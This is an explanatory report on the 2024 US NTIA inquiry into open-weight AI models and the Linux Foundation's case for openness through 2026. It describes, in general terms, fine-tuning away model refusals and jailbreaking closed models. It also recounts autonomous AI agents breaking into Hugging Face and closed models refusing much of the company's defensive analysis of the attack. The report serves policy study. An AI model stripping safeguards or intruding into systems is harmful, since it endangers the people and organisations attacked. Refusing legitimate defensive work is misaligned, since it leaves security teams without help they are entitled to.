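# The Linux Foundation and the 2024 US inquiry into open-weight AI models

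## What the US government asked in February 2024, and who the Linux Foundation is

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a public consultation on whether powerful open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, need rules of their own. The NTIA is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In July it recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. The Linux Foundation is a US nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. It argues that AI should be open too, and its members include several of the largest AI companies.

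### Model weights and what publishing them changes

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on a long series of numbers inside the model, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights using a very large set of examples until the model does what its developers want. The trained weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and the hardware to run them can use the model.

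Many leading developers keep those files private. A ChatGPT user types into a web page, or connects a program to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers send back the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files instead. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that closed the inquiry, describes the consequences of doing so.

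Anyone can then adapt the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples, such as text in a language it handles badly. This takes far less money, computing power and skill than training a model from nothing, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and often add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A person who has the weights can train the refusals away and leave the filters off, then post the altered model so that others need no skill to use it without the safeguards.

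Closed models are vulnerable to this too. People "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune them through an API. But the company can screen what users send and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning. NTIA found that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

The developer also cannot take the weights back. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete its copy, but everyone who has downloaded the files can still share them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

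Finally, people can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can use it on confidential records without sending them to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see who is misusing it. However, large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to succeed than it would be against someone using a laptop.

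### Degrees of openness

A developer can release a model's weights, code, training data and documentation in any combination. With the weights alone, an outsider can run and adapt the model but cannot repeat its training or examine its training data. Documentation can supply some of the missing information. A "model card" describes a model's intended uses and test results, and a "data sheet" describes how the developer assembled the training data. Developers can publish both documents for closed models too.

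Access to the weights can also be partial. Under structured access, a developer might give them only to vetted researchers. In a staged release, the developer releases components gradually and checks for problems before releasing more. Some licences forbid particular uses, though NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. A company can also build a closed product on top of an open model.

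NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), acknowledged that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had a settled definition. The Model Openness Framework, written by Linux Foundation authors, is one attempt to define openness. It ranks models by which components are released and under what licences.

### Marginal risk

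The inquiry was about the marginal risk of open-weight models, since closed models and libraries may also help someone do harm. NTIA defined marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or other technologies, and it treated benefits the same way. The agency later turned this definition into a test with three conditions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each try to find out how to make a dangerous substance. With a search engine, 10 of them piece together a usable account from published sources. With a closed model, only 12 succeed, because it refuses most requests and the company blocks some of the people who get round the refusals. With an open model stripped of its safeguards, only 13 succeed, because nearly all the information it provides was already on the web. The open model's marginal effect is therefore one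 more success than with the closed model and three more than with the search engine.

Now suppose a later generation of models can explain steps that no published source explains. The search engine still helps 10 people. The closed model, with its safeguards, helps 15, and the open model helps 40. The open model's marginal effect over the closed model is now 25 people, although the models are released in the same way as before.

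If the closed model's safeguards were so poor that it helped 38 people, the marginal risk of the open one would drop to two, even though the world would be more dangerous. NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of both kinds need managing. The measure is attractive because it keeps the government from restricting open models for dangers that closed models and search engines share.

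In mid-2024, NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It expected that this might change with models that had better multi-step reasoning or were trained on specialised data. It also noted that information may not be the main obstacle, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

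### Executive Order 14110 and the request for comment

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the Order (Federal Register, 2023) states that making weights public can bring both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks". It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society and send the President a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research (including AI safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

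The section applied to "dual-use foundation models". In the Order's definition, such a model:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (training on raw material without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, a count that for practical purposes is the number of weights;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

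The Order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This matters for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

The size requirement fits less well. NTIA took it to mean at least 10 billion parameters and admitted that many capable open-weight models were smaller, which left them outside the report's scope. It added that better designs and training methods let small models do what once required larger ones, so a fixed minimum covers a smaller share of capable models over time.

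NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. The request contained nine questions, most with several parts, and respondents could choose which to answer. Anyone could respond within 30 days, by 27 March, and the answers would go on the public record.

| Question | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | How to define "open" and "widely available" |
| 2 | Risks of public weights compared with those of non-public weights |
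| 3 | Benefits compared with fully closed models |
| 4 | Whether releasing other components changes the risks or benefits |
| 5 | Technical matters: testing, safeguards, secure storage, regaining control |
| 6 | Legal and business matters, including licences and competition |
| 7 | Voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms, and who should lead them |
| 8 | How to make decisions now that will hold up as the technology changes |
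| 9 | Anything else |

Some parts were more pointed than the headings suggest. NTIA asked how long open models take to match newly released closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. It asked whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, and whether particular people or organisations should be denied access to open-weight models. In question 6a, it asked how far open-source software policy is a fair analogy for the release of weights and what its history can teach, a subject on which few organisations had more experience than the Linux Foundation.

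The request's background section has three paragraphs on the benefits of open models, among them wider access for small firms, help for scientific research and outside scrutiny of AI systems. One paragraph covers the risks, which include attacks on closed models, fake intimate images and mass disinformation.

Section 4.6 of the Order told NTIA to run a consultation and write a report, but gave it no power to restrict a release. Section 4.2 was firmer and told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their training of dual-use models, who held the weights and how they protected them. Until the department set its own criteria, this duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. NTIA asked in question 8 of its request whether such a threshold would stay useful. *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from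 NIST, the federal standards institute, confirms that President Trump rescinded the whole Order on 20 January 2025.

### The Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation says it was founded in 2000. It gives open-source projects a neutral legal home, so that competing companies can work on shared code without any one of them owning it. It also runs infrastructure, conferences and training for these projects. Besides Linux, they include Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training AI models.

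Legally, the Linux Foundation is closer to a trade association than to a charity. Its *Bylaws* (2024) describe an Oregon mutual benefit corporation under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, the section for business leagues. They took their present form on 7 March 2024, during the comment period. Each Platinum member, the highest class, appoints one of its own people to the board, up to a limit of 20. Gold members elect three directors, Silver members elect one, and the board may appoint five more. If every seat were filled, member companies would choose 24 of the 29 directors. Nonprofits and government bodies can join only as non-voting associates. Individuals once had a say in choosing directors, but an earlier change to the bylaws ended that. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*, the change increased the power of the corporate members.

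Those members also provide much of the money. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecast revenue of $311.3 million. Memberships and donations made up $133.3 million of it (43%), services to projects $83.6 million, events $58.6 million and training $29.6 million. Of the $284.8 million in planned spending, $181.9 million was for project support and $8.4 million for the Linux kernel. In a funding agreement, KernelCI (2018), a testing project for the kernel, listed Linux Foundation membership fees of $500,000 a year for the top tier, $100,000 for Gold, and $5,000 to $20,000 for other companies depending on size. Current fees may differ.

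Two bodies within the Foundation, LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation, hold most of its AI work. At the end of 2025 they had 66 projects between them and over 100 members. The best known projects are tools for making and running models, such as DeepSpeed, which makes it practical to train very large models across many processors, and vLLM, which runs finished language models efficiently. Jim Zemlin, the Foundation's executive director, wrote in the annual report that there had been no "Linux" of AI models able to compete with the large proprietary systems. Even so, the Foundation has a practical interest in open weights, because an outside company can only run a model on vLLM if it can get the weights.

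The members' interests in a restriction on open weights differ. In February 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) reported nearly 2,000 members, including Platinum members Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei, IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat, Intel and Oracle. In 2024 NTIA had listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers that had released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models. Meta, whose Llama 2 was open-weight, stood to lose directly from a restriction. Google and Microsoft also sold access to closed models, and a restriction might have protected those models from some cheap competition. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance are also members. Cloud companies and chipmakers can earn money from open or closed models.

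Closed-model companies became more visibly involved after the inquiry. In December 2025 the Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation to manage shared standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its Platinum members. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. The Linux Foundation's 2025 annual report also lists a director from OpenAI on the Linux Foundation's own board, but a later Linux Foundation list of directors includes no one from OpenAI. Companies like these can support open standards for connecting AI systems while keeping their best weights private, so their membership is weak evidence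 of what they wanted from NTIA.

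## The Linux Foundation's case for openness, from March 2024 to 2026

Searches turned up no comment to NTIA from the Linux Foundation, though one may be among the hundreds on the docket. The Foundation does not appear in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, in which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, presented a selection of the 362 comments. It also did not sign *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter of 25 March 2024 that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted and 23 organisations signed. This section therefore relies on other documents for the Foundation's views, mainly a technical paper that Linux Foundation authors posted in March 2024 and a policy statement of July 2026.

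### The Model Openness Framework

The technical paper is about what developers mean when they call a model open. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop "openwashing", in which a developer promotes a model as open source but attaches its own restrictive licence. Some of these licences forbid people to train other models on the model's outputs, and others make users negotiate a new licence once they meet some condition. Meta's Llama 2 licence is one of those that White and colleagues rejected as not open source. They also objected to people fine-tuning a restricted model and publishing the result under an open-source licence, which the original terms do not allow.

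They argued that part of the confusion comes from using one word for two things, so they separated "openness", which depends on the licence, from "completeness", which depends on how much the developer releases. In their scheme, a model can be more or less complete, but it is either open or not, as has always been the case for open-source software.

The framework divides a release into 16 components, including the training data and the code that prepared it, the model's architecture (the design of the network), the weights, the code for training and running the model, the tests and their results, and several kinds of documentation. Sample outputs are optional. The developer adds a configuration file that lists each component and its licence. A release falls into one of three classes, and each class includes everything in the one below it.

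| Class | What the developer must release | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | Use, change and share the model, including commercially |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data and supporting tools | Check the developer's test results and debug the model |
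| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, the training data and the code that prepared it, training logs, and weights saved during training | Examine the data and try to repeat the training |

Each type of component needs a suitable licence. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Documents need a permissive content licence, such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY 4.0). For data, White and colleagues recommended the Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement or CC BY 4.0.

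White and colleagues counted weights as data, because weights are numbers and not instructions that a programmer wrote. This raised a problem for the many developers who had been releasing weights under Apache 2.0, since most software licences do not mention data or the right to change and redistribute weights. White and colleagues warned that a developer might exploit the gap by demanding royalties once many people depended on its model, though no court had tested the point.

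BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters from the grassroots research project BigScience, shows how the classification works.

1. The developer lists everything in the release, with the licence for each item. For BLOOM, the list includes the weights.
2. The developer matches each item to one of the 16 components. BLOOM's weights count as "model parameters".
3. The developer checks the licences. BigScience released BLOOM under OpenRAIL, which restricts how people may use the model. Any such restriction disqualifies a component.
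4. The developer looks for the highest class in which every required component passes. All three classes require openly licensed weights, so BLOOM does not qualify for any of them. White and colleagues called it "source available".

If BLOOM had passed, BigScience could have declared the model's class and displayed a badge. No central authority checks these declarations, but anyone can file a dispute. White and colleagues contrasted BLOOM with GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI. They called GPT-J open because its licence was Apache 2.0, which is hard to reconcile with their advice against using software licences for weights.

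The distinction between these two models would have been of little use to NTIA, because anyone can download the weights of both. BLOOM's licence is unlikely to deter someone who intends to misuse the model. The framework disqualifies a developer for trying to forbid harmful uses, because it treats all restrictions on use alike.

The classes do not indicate how dangerous a model is either. If a developer releases a model that can help design a pathogen, and publishes the weights, training data, code and all the documents under open licences, the release is in Class I. Without the data card, the release would be in no class, although the weights would be just as useful for designing a pathogen. The framework does not measure marginal risk, which NTIA was trying to assess. White and colleagues listed AI safety, security and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) as out of scope. They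 acknowledged that open models could produce disinformation and illegal content, and called balancing the benefits and risks a "critical challenge", but did not propose how to do it.

The framework was more relevant to NTIA's first and fourth questions, on how to define openness and on whether releasing other components changes the risks or benefits. It shows that documentation only partly makes up for missing code and data, because outsiders cannot confirm all of a developer's claims about a Class III release.

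### The July 2026 statement

By the summer of 2026 the Foundation was arguing directly about policy. On 24 July it was one of the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter also signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, described the letter as a warning to Washington not to over-restrict AI in the way some had feared open-source software would be restricted in the 1980s. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although most of their models are closed. Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared on 27 July.

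The same day, the Linux Foundation published its own case, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which gives three benefits of open weights. The first is access, because a university or a small company can build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading developer's prices for routine work. The second is competition among model developers and among makers of chips, applications and services. The third is control, because an organisation that holds the weights does not depend on a single provider.

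These benefits follow fairly directly from having the weights, but the Foundation gave little evidence of their size. It cited estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial software codebases contain open-source components. Those estimates show how widely companies use open-source software, but they are little evidence of how much companies would gain from open models.

More ambitiously, the Foundation claimed that openness makes AI safer. It acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace. But it argued that closing the ecosystem would be the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need equally capable models to detect and understand attacks. It also argued that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and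 that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The Foundation also announced it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in AI software. It listed 37 partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Nvidia contributed NOOA, an open-source framework for AI agents meant to make their behaviour easier to test and trace. NOOA deals with the "harness", the software around a model that supplies it with information and lets it take actions.

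The Linux Foundation asked governments to address "specific, demonstrated harms" with targeted measures and to avoid sweeping restrictions on open methods. Its one specific concern was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A company can use distillation to copy a competitor's closed model, but developers also use it to make smaller models, and the Foundation did not want rules against copying to restrict that legitimate use. It did not say which measures would suit a dangerous open-weight model. Restricting weights only after harm has been demonstrated is also difficult, because people will already have copies.

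The statement covers many more models than the 2024 framework would call open. It describes an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, and doesn't mention licences, training data or the three classes. The Foundation told policymakers that what mattered was whether a system was "transparent and secure" or "opaque and unexamined". The reasoning of White and colleagues implies that a developer that publishes only weights has left much of the model opaque.

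### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Linux Foundation cited a recent incident at Hugging Face as evidence that defenders need open models. By its account, the company faced an "imminent cyberattack", could not respond with closed models, and was able to analyse the attack and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The attack was over, or at least well under way, when it turned to an open model. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

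To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face staff had to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code from their logs. The Stack quotes Hugging Face as saying that it first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

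The Foundation was therefore right that an open model did a job for the defenders that closed models did not do. But "only because" is a stronger claim, since guardrails stopped the closed models, and a provider could relax those for verified security teams without publishing any weights. Hugging Face also has an interest in the argument, because its business depends on open models and it belongs to the Alliance.

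The incident favours neither side as clearly as the Foundation suggested. GLM 5.2 was useful because it processed material that the closed providers blocked, and an attacker could run it the same way. But the attack on Hugging Face came from closed models, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it. Fortune reported that OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released.

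### The analogy with open-source software

The Linux Foundation bases its security argument on the history of open-source software. When a project publishes its source code, outsiders can read it and report flaws. A maintainer writes a patch, and people install it because the flaw puts them at risk. The Foundation wrote that AI now needs the practices that made this work, including transparent review and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities.

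NTIA had asked in 2024 how far the analogy with open-source software holds for model weights. One of the more detailed answers came from Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), he agreed that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, but thought the security implications were different.

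One difference is that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. A model's behaviour comes from a great many weights acting together, so a single weight doesn't have a purpose that someone can work out, as a line of code usually does. Withers argued that this makes it impractical to isolate a particular bug or backdoor (a hidden flaw planted on purpose). Even when researchers understand a weakness in general terms, they often have no reliable way to fix it.

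His other objection, about misuse, is more fundamental. Publishing code helps protect users from attackers who exploit its flaws. With a powerful AI model, the user may be the attacker, and the model may be working properly. Publishing the weights makes it easier for them to remove the safeguards. A patch doesn't help, because the people it is meant to stop have no reason to install it.

This is also why it matters more that a developer cannot recall weights. Nobody can recall old copies of Linux either, but most people who run them want to be secure and can update. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a released model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the capability can keep the old one. Withers pointed out that new techniques may bring out capabilities that were unknown at release, and gave the example of a government fine-tuning an open model on its secret collection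 of software exploits. In 2024 he wrote that AI did not yet have sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this is no longer true, at least of closed models.

Improvements to a model are also harder to add to the original. Someone who fixes a bug in Linux can send the maintainers a few changed lines to read, test and add to the main version. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which the original developer cannot review line by line to see what else has changed. People can publish their altered models, but that produces many separate versions and does not necessarily improve the original.

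Supporters of open models have a good answer to the objection about reading, which is that researchers can learn a lot from weights by experiment. They can observe what happens inside the model as it runs, fine-tune it to see which behaviours appear, and design attacks that use this inside information. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* cited work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that such access allows stronger audits than questioning a model from outside. Withers himself noted that such access seems to help researchers discover particularly strong attacks. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, GitHub told NTIA that researchers had credited open models with helping their work on AI safety and security.

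Finding a flaw does not fix it, however, and some of this research requires more than the weights. EleutherAI's comment, in the same summary, mentions checking the training data for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use. Researchers can do this only if the developer releases the data, which only Class I of the Model Openness Framework requires.

The Foundation's answer on misuse is less complete. Its argument that defenders need equally capable models is plausible in cybersecurity, where a company can use a model to find and fix holes in its own systems before an attacker finds them. The argument is harder to apply to biological weapons, because no software update can protect a population from a new pathogen. The joint letter's signatories thought that enforcing laws against particular harms, such as civil rights violations, would work better than broad restrictions on general-purpose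 software. Such enforcement can deter people whom the authorities can identify and reach, but it does not stop anyone else from using the model.

The signatories also used the analogy in a legal argument. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The signatories suggested that courts might object to export controls on weights for similar reasons. But programmers can exchange ideas through code because they can read it, so the difficulty Withers raised about weights could weaken the legal argument too.

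The analogy works much better for the harness, which is ordinary software that people can read, report bugs in and patch. The Linux Foundation argued that the harness largely determines how an agent behaves in practice, and that safety work had concentrated too much on the model. If so, the Foundation's experience with software security is directly useful. But an open harness can run a closed model, so this part of the Foundation's case does not require anyone to publish weights.

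## How other respondents answered in March 2024

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April 2024 that it had received 332 written comments, and its July report gives the same number. The Open Source Initiative counted 362, and neither organization explains the difference. Late submissions may account for part of it, since NTIA cites a response dated May 2024 from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The total number of comments indicates little about the balance of opinion, and selections from the docket can mislead. The Open Source Initiative summarised 31 comments, nearly all favourable to open models. It left out the comments from OpenAI and from three organisations more worried about dangerous models: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

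Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, which the Linux Foundation listed as Platinum members in 2026, each sent NTIA their own comments. All five supported open models in some form, so NTIA received that view from the Foundation's largest members whether or not the Foundation filed a comment.

### Whether to restrict open weights

Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, was one of the firmest opponents of restriction. In a passage that NTIA quoted, it wrote that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks" and that the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models. It wanted regulation to target companies that deploy such models to consumers or in high-risk settings. Such rules would cover a bank or a hospital but do little about someone who downloads a model to misuse it in private.

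Other opponents were more open to changing their minds. GitHub (2024), the main website for sharing open-source code, told NTIA that the consultation could help create a framework for deciding later whether policy measures were needed, but it did not think the evidence available in 2024 justified restrictions. Meta asked for common standards for assessing risk and argued that making American open models widely available was in the national interest. The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, warned against broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks. It added that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its rules.

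The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy institute, compared open models with encryption, another technology that governments have tried to restrict. It argued that restricting weights would not reduce the risk but would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. The comparison is most persuasive about enforcement, because both are files that people can copy across borders. The research organisation RAND raised a related difficulty in a passage that NTIA quoted: any attempt at control should consider which foreign actors could build equally capable models themselves.

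OpenAI (2024) gave the clearest example of what a developer can do when it keeps the weights private. Working with Microsoft, it had found and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. It wrote that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA drew a different lesson, that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI could cut the hackers off, but they could then have turned to another model, and OpenAI did not say how much the disruption had set them back.

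OpenAI did not ask for a ban either. It wanted developers to test models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more for catastrophic risks before release, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. It said testers should also fine-tune a model as an attacker might. If a model proved dangerous, the developer would have to reduce the risk before releasing it. OpenAI acknowledged that users can often remove an open model's safeguards, so it suggested strengthening defences outside the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving infrastructure companies early access to models so they could find their own weaknesses.

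Cheaper models would be exempt from this testing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that renting the hardware to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million, so the exemption would probably have covered the best-known open models of the time.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that officials work out how to apply existing export controls to the weights of models that could substantially help someone create a new pandemic virus or bring back one that is extinct or exists only in laboratories. The Commerce Department can already restrict the export of software and data that might help someone make biological weapons, and in rare and controversial cases the government has used export controls to stop people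 publishing files. Officials would have to decide which capabilities justified a control, and whether similar models would be available from countries beyond the reach of US controls.

It did not want the government to impose such controls in 2024, but it wanted them prepared early because others can easily extend an open model. The developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA and proteins, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) from its training data as a precaution. Less than a month after they released the weights, someone had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. Gene therapy researchers commonly use these viruses, so the example isn't evidence of harm, but it shows that the precaution was easy to undo. Evo had 7 billion parameters, which put it below the Executive Order's size threshold.

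The Center for AI Policy, in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), went further and recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

Stanford HAI (2024) published a comment by 21 researchers, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, who took a position between these. They thought there was too little evidence for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation about the risks.

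| Respondent | Position on restriction | Main reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Against, even for the most capable models | Benefits substantially outweigh added risks | Sells AI software to businesses |
| GitHub | Against on the evidence of 2024 | Too little evidence of added risk | Hosts open-source projects; owned by Microsoft |
| Meta | For wide availability, with common standards for assessing risk | Benefits to the US and wider access to AI | Publishes the Llama models |
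| CDT | Against broad regulation of open models | Real benefits at stake, speculative risks | Civil liberties nonprofit |
| Stanford HAI | No decisive recommendation yet | Most studies do not establish added risk | Academic research; some signatories worked for open-source groups |
| OpenAI | Test the costliest models before any kind of release | Future models might pose catastrophic risks | Sells access to closed models |
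| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare narrow export controls, but do not impose them yet | Future models might help cause a pandemic | Biosecurity research |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of high-risk models from wide release | Some models may be too dangerous to publish | AI policy advocacy |

In July 2026, the Linux Foundation called for targeted measures against demonstrated harms, a position closest to those of GitHub and Meta. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted narrow measures, so it and the Linux Foundation differ more about when the government should have a rule ready than about how broad the rule should be.

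### What evidence a restriction would need

Respondents who disagreed about restriction mostly agreed that NTIA should look at marginal risk. NTIA quoted Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and many others making this point. Much of the argument drew on the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted a method from computer security into a six-step assessment. They tried it on the use of image models to make fake sexual images of real people.

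1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts name the misuse, who would do it and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 with older techniques.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across platforms.
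4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the result with people who have no technical skill. Developers of closed models can block such requests, though not perfectly. Open models had already caused documented harm.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Some of these models run on a phone, so it is too late to contain them. Authorities and websites can still act against models tailored to this purpose and against the images themselves.
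6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will keep misusing the old ones, and images can spread through encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but not in automated searches for security flaws. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's, since both are looking for flaws.

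They based their low estimate on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need rechecking as models improve, especially after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

The researchers also applied the six steps to seven published studies of different misuses and found six of them incomplete. The exception, according to Stanford HAI, was a study by David Thiel and colleagues of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which showed an added risk that existing defences did not adequately address. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. An incomplete study is also not evidence that the risk is low, and people disagree about what the government should do while that question remains open.

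The Stanford HAI comment called for substantial empirical evidence before the government placed substantive requirements on developers. It recommended more research funding and suggested requiring companies to disclose information. According to the comment, the best place to intervene might be downstream of the model, for example at the websites that spread abusive images.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted marginal risk as the right measure but objected to estimating it from existing models. Small studies in 2023 had found that language models were not significantly more helpful than search engines for planning a biological attack. But none had formally measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help, or tested a language model together with a biological design tool. Laboratory automation was also reducing the practical skill an attacker would need.

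OpenAI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interpreted the same experiment differently. OpenAI had tested whether access to GPT-4 helped people with tasks involved in making a biological threat, and it told NTIA that the study had found "no significant marginal risk". The Center pointed out that experts with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. Chance could explain the improvement, but the improvement may still have been real, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The result is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 was not a dramatic help, but much weaker evidence about its successors.

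NTIA accepted the general point that tests on released models cannot measure the risk of a future release. This is a problem for anyone, including the Linux Foundation, who wants strong evidence before a restriction, because much of that evidence will come from models that people have already downloaded.

The six-step method has other limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues listed themselves. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside the possibility of AI escaping human control as speculative. This was the main concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI smarter than humans. The Executive Order's definition of a dual-use model also included this danger, so an assessment that omits it covers only part of what the President had asked about.

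The wide support for marginal risk was also less independent than it looks. Employees of GitHub, Meta, Hugging Face, CDT and EleutherAI helped write the paper, though in a personal capacity, and all five organizations sent comments to NTIA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's support is better evidence of independent agreement, because nobody there helped write the paper and the center was more worried about open models.

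### Whether the benefits require public weights

Some respondents thought developers could provide most of the benefits without publishing the weights. In a passage that NTIA quoted, the Transformative Futures Institute proposed structured access for a wide range of users, for instance through an API. The developer could then block dangerous requests and keep testing the model. Anthony Barrett, who commented as an individual, noted that people can remove safeguards relatively easily once they have the weights.

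OpenAI described its experience with staged release. In 2019 it was unsure whether criminals would use GPT-2 to write phishing emails, so it published a small version first and watched for misuse. When it saw no significant misuse, it released the full weights, a step that is irreversible even in a staged release. It chose to sell access to the more capable GPT-3 through an API instead, partly because it could change that access later and partly because the revenue paid for its research.

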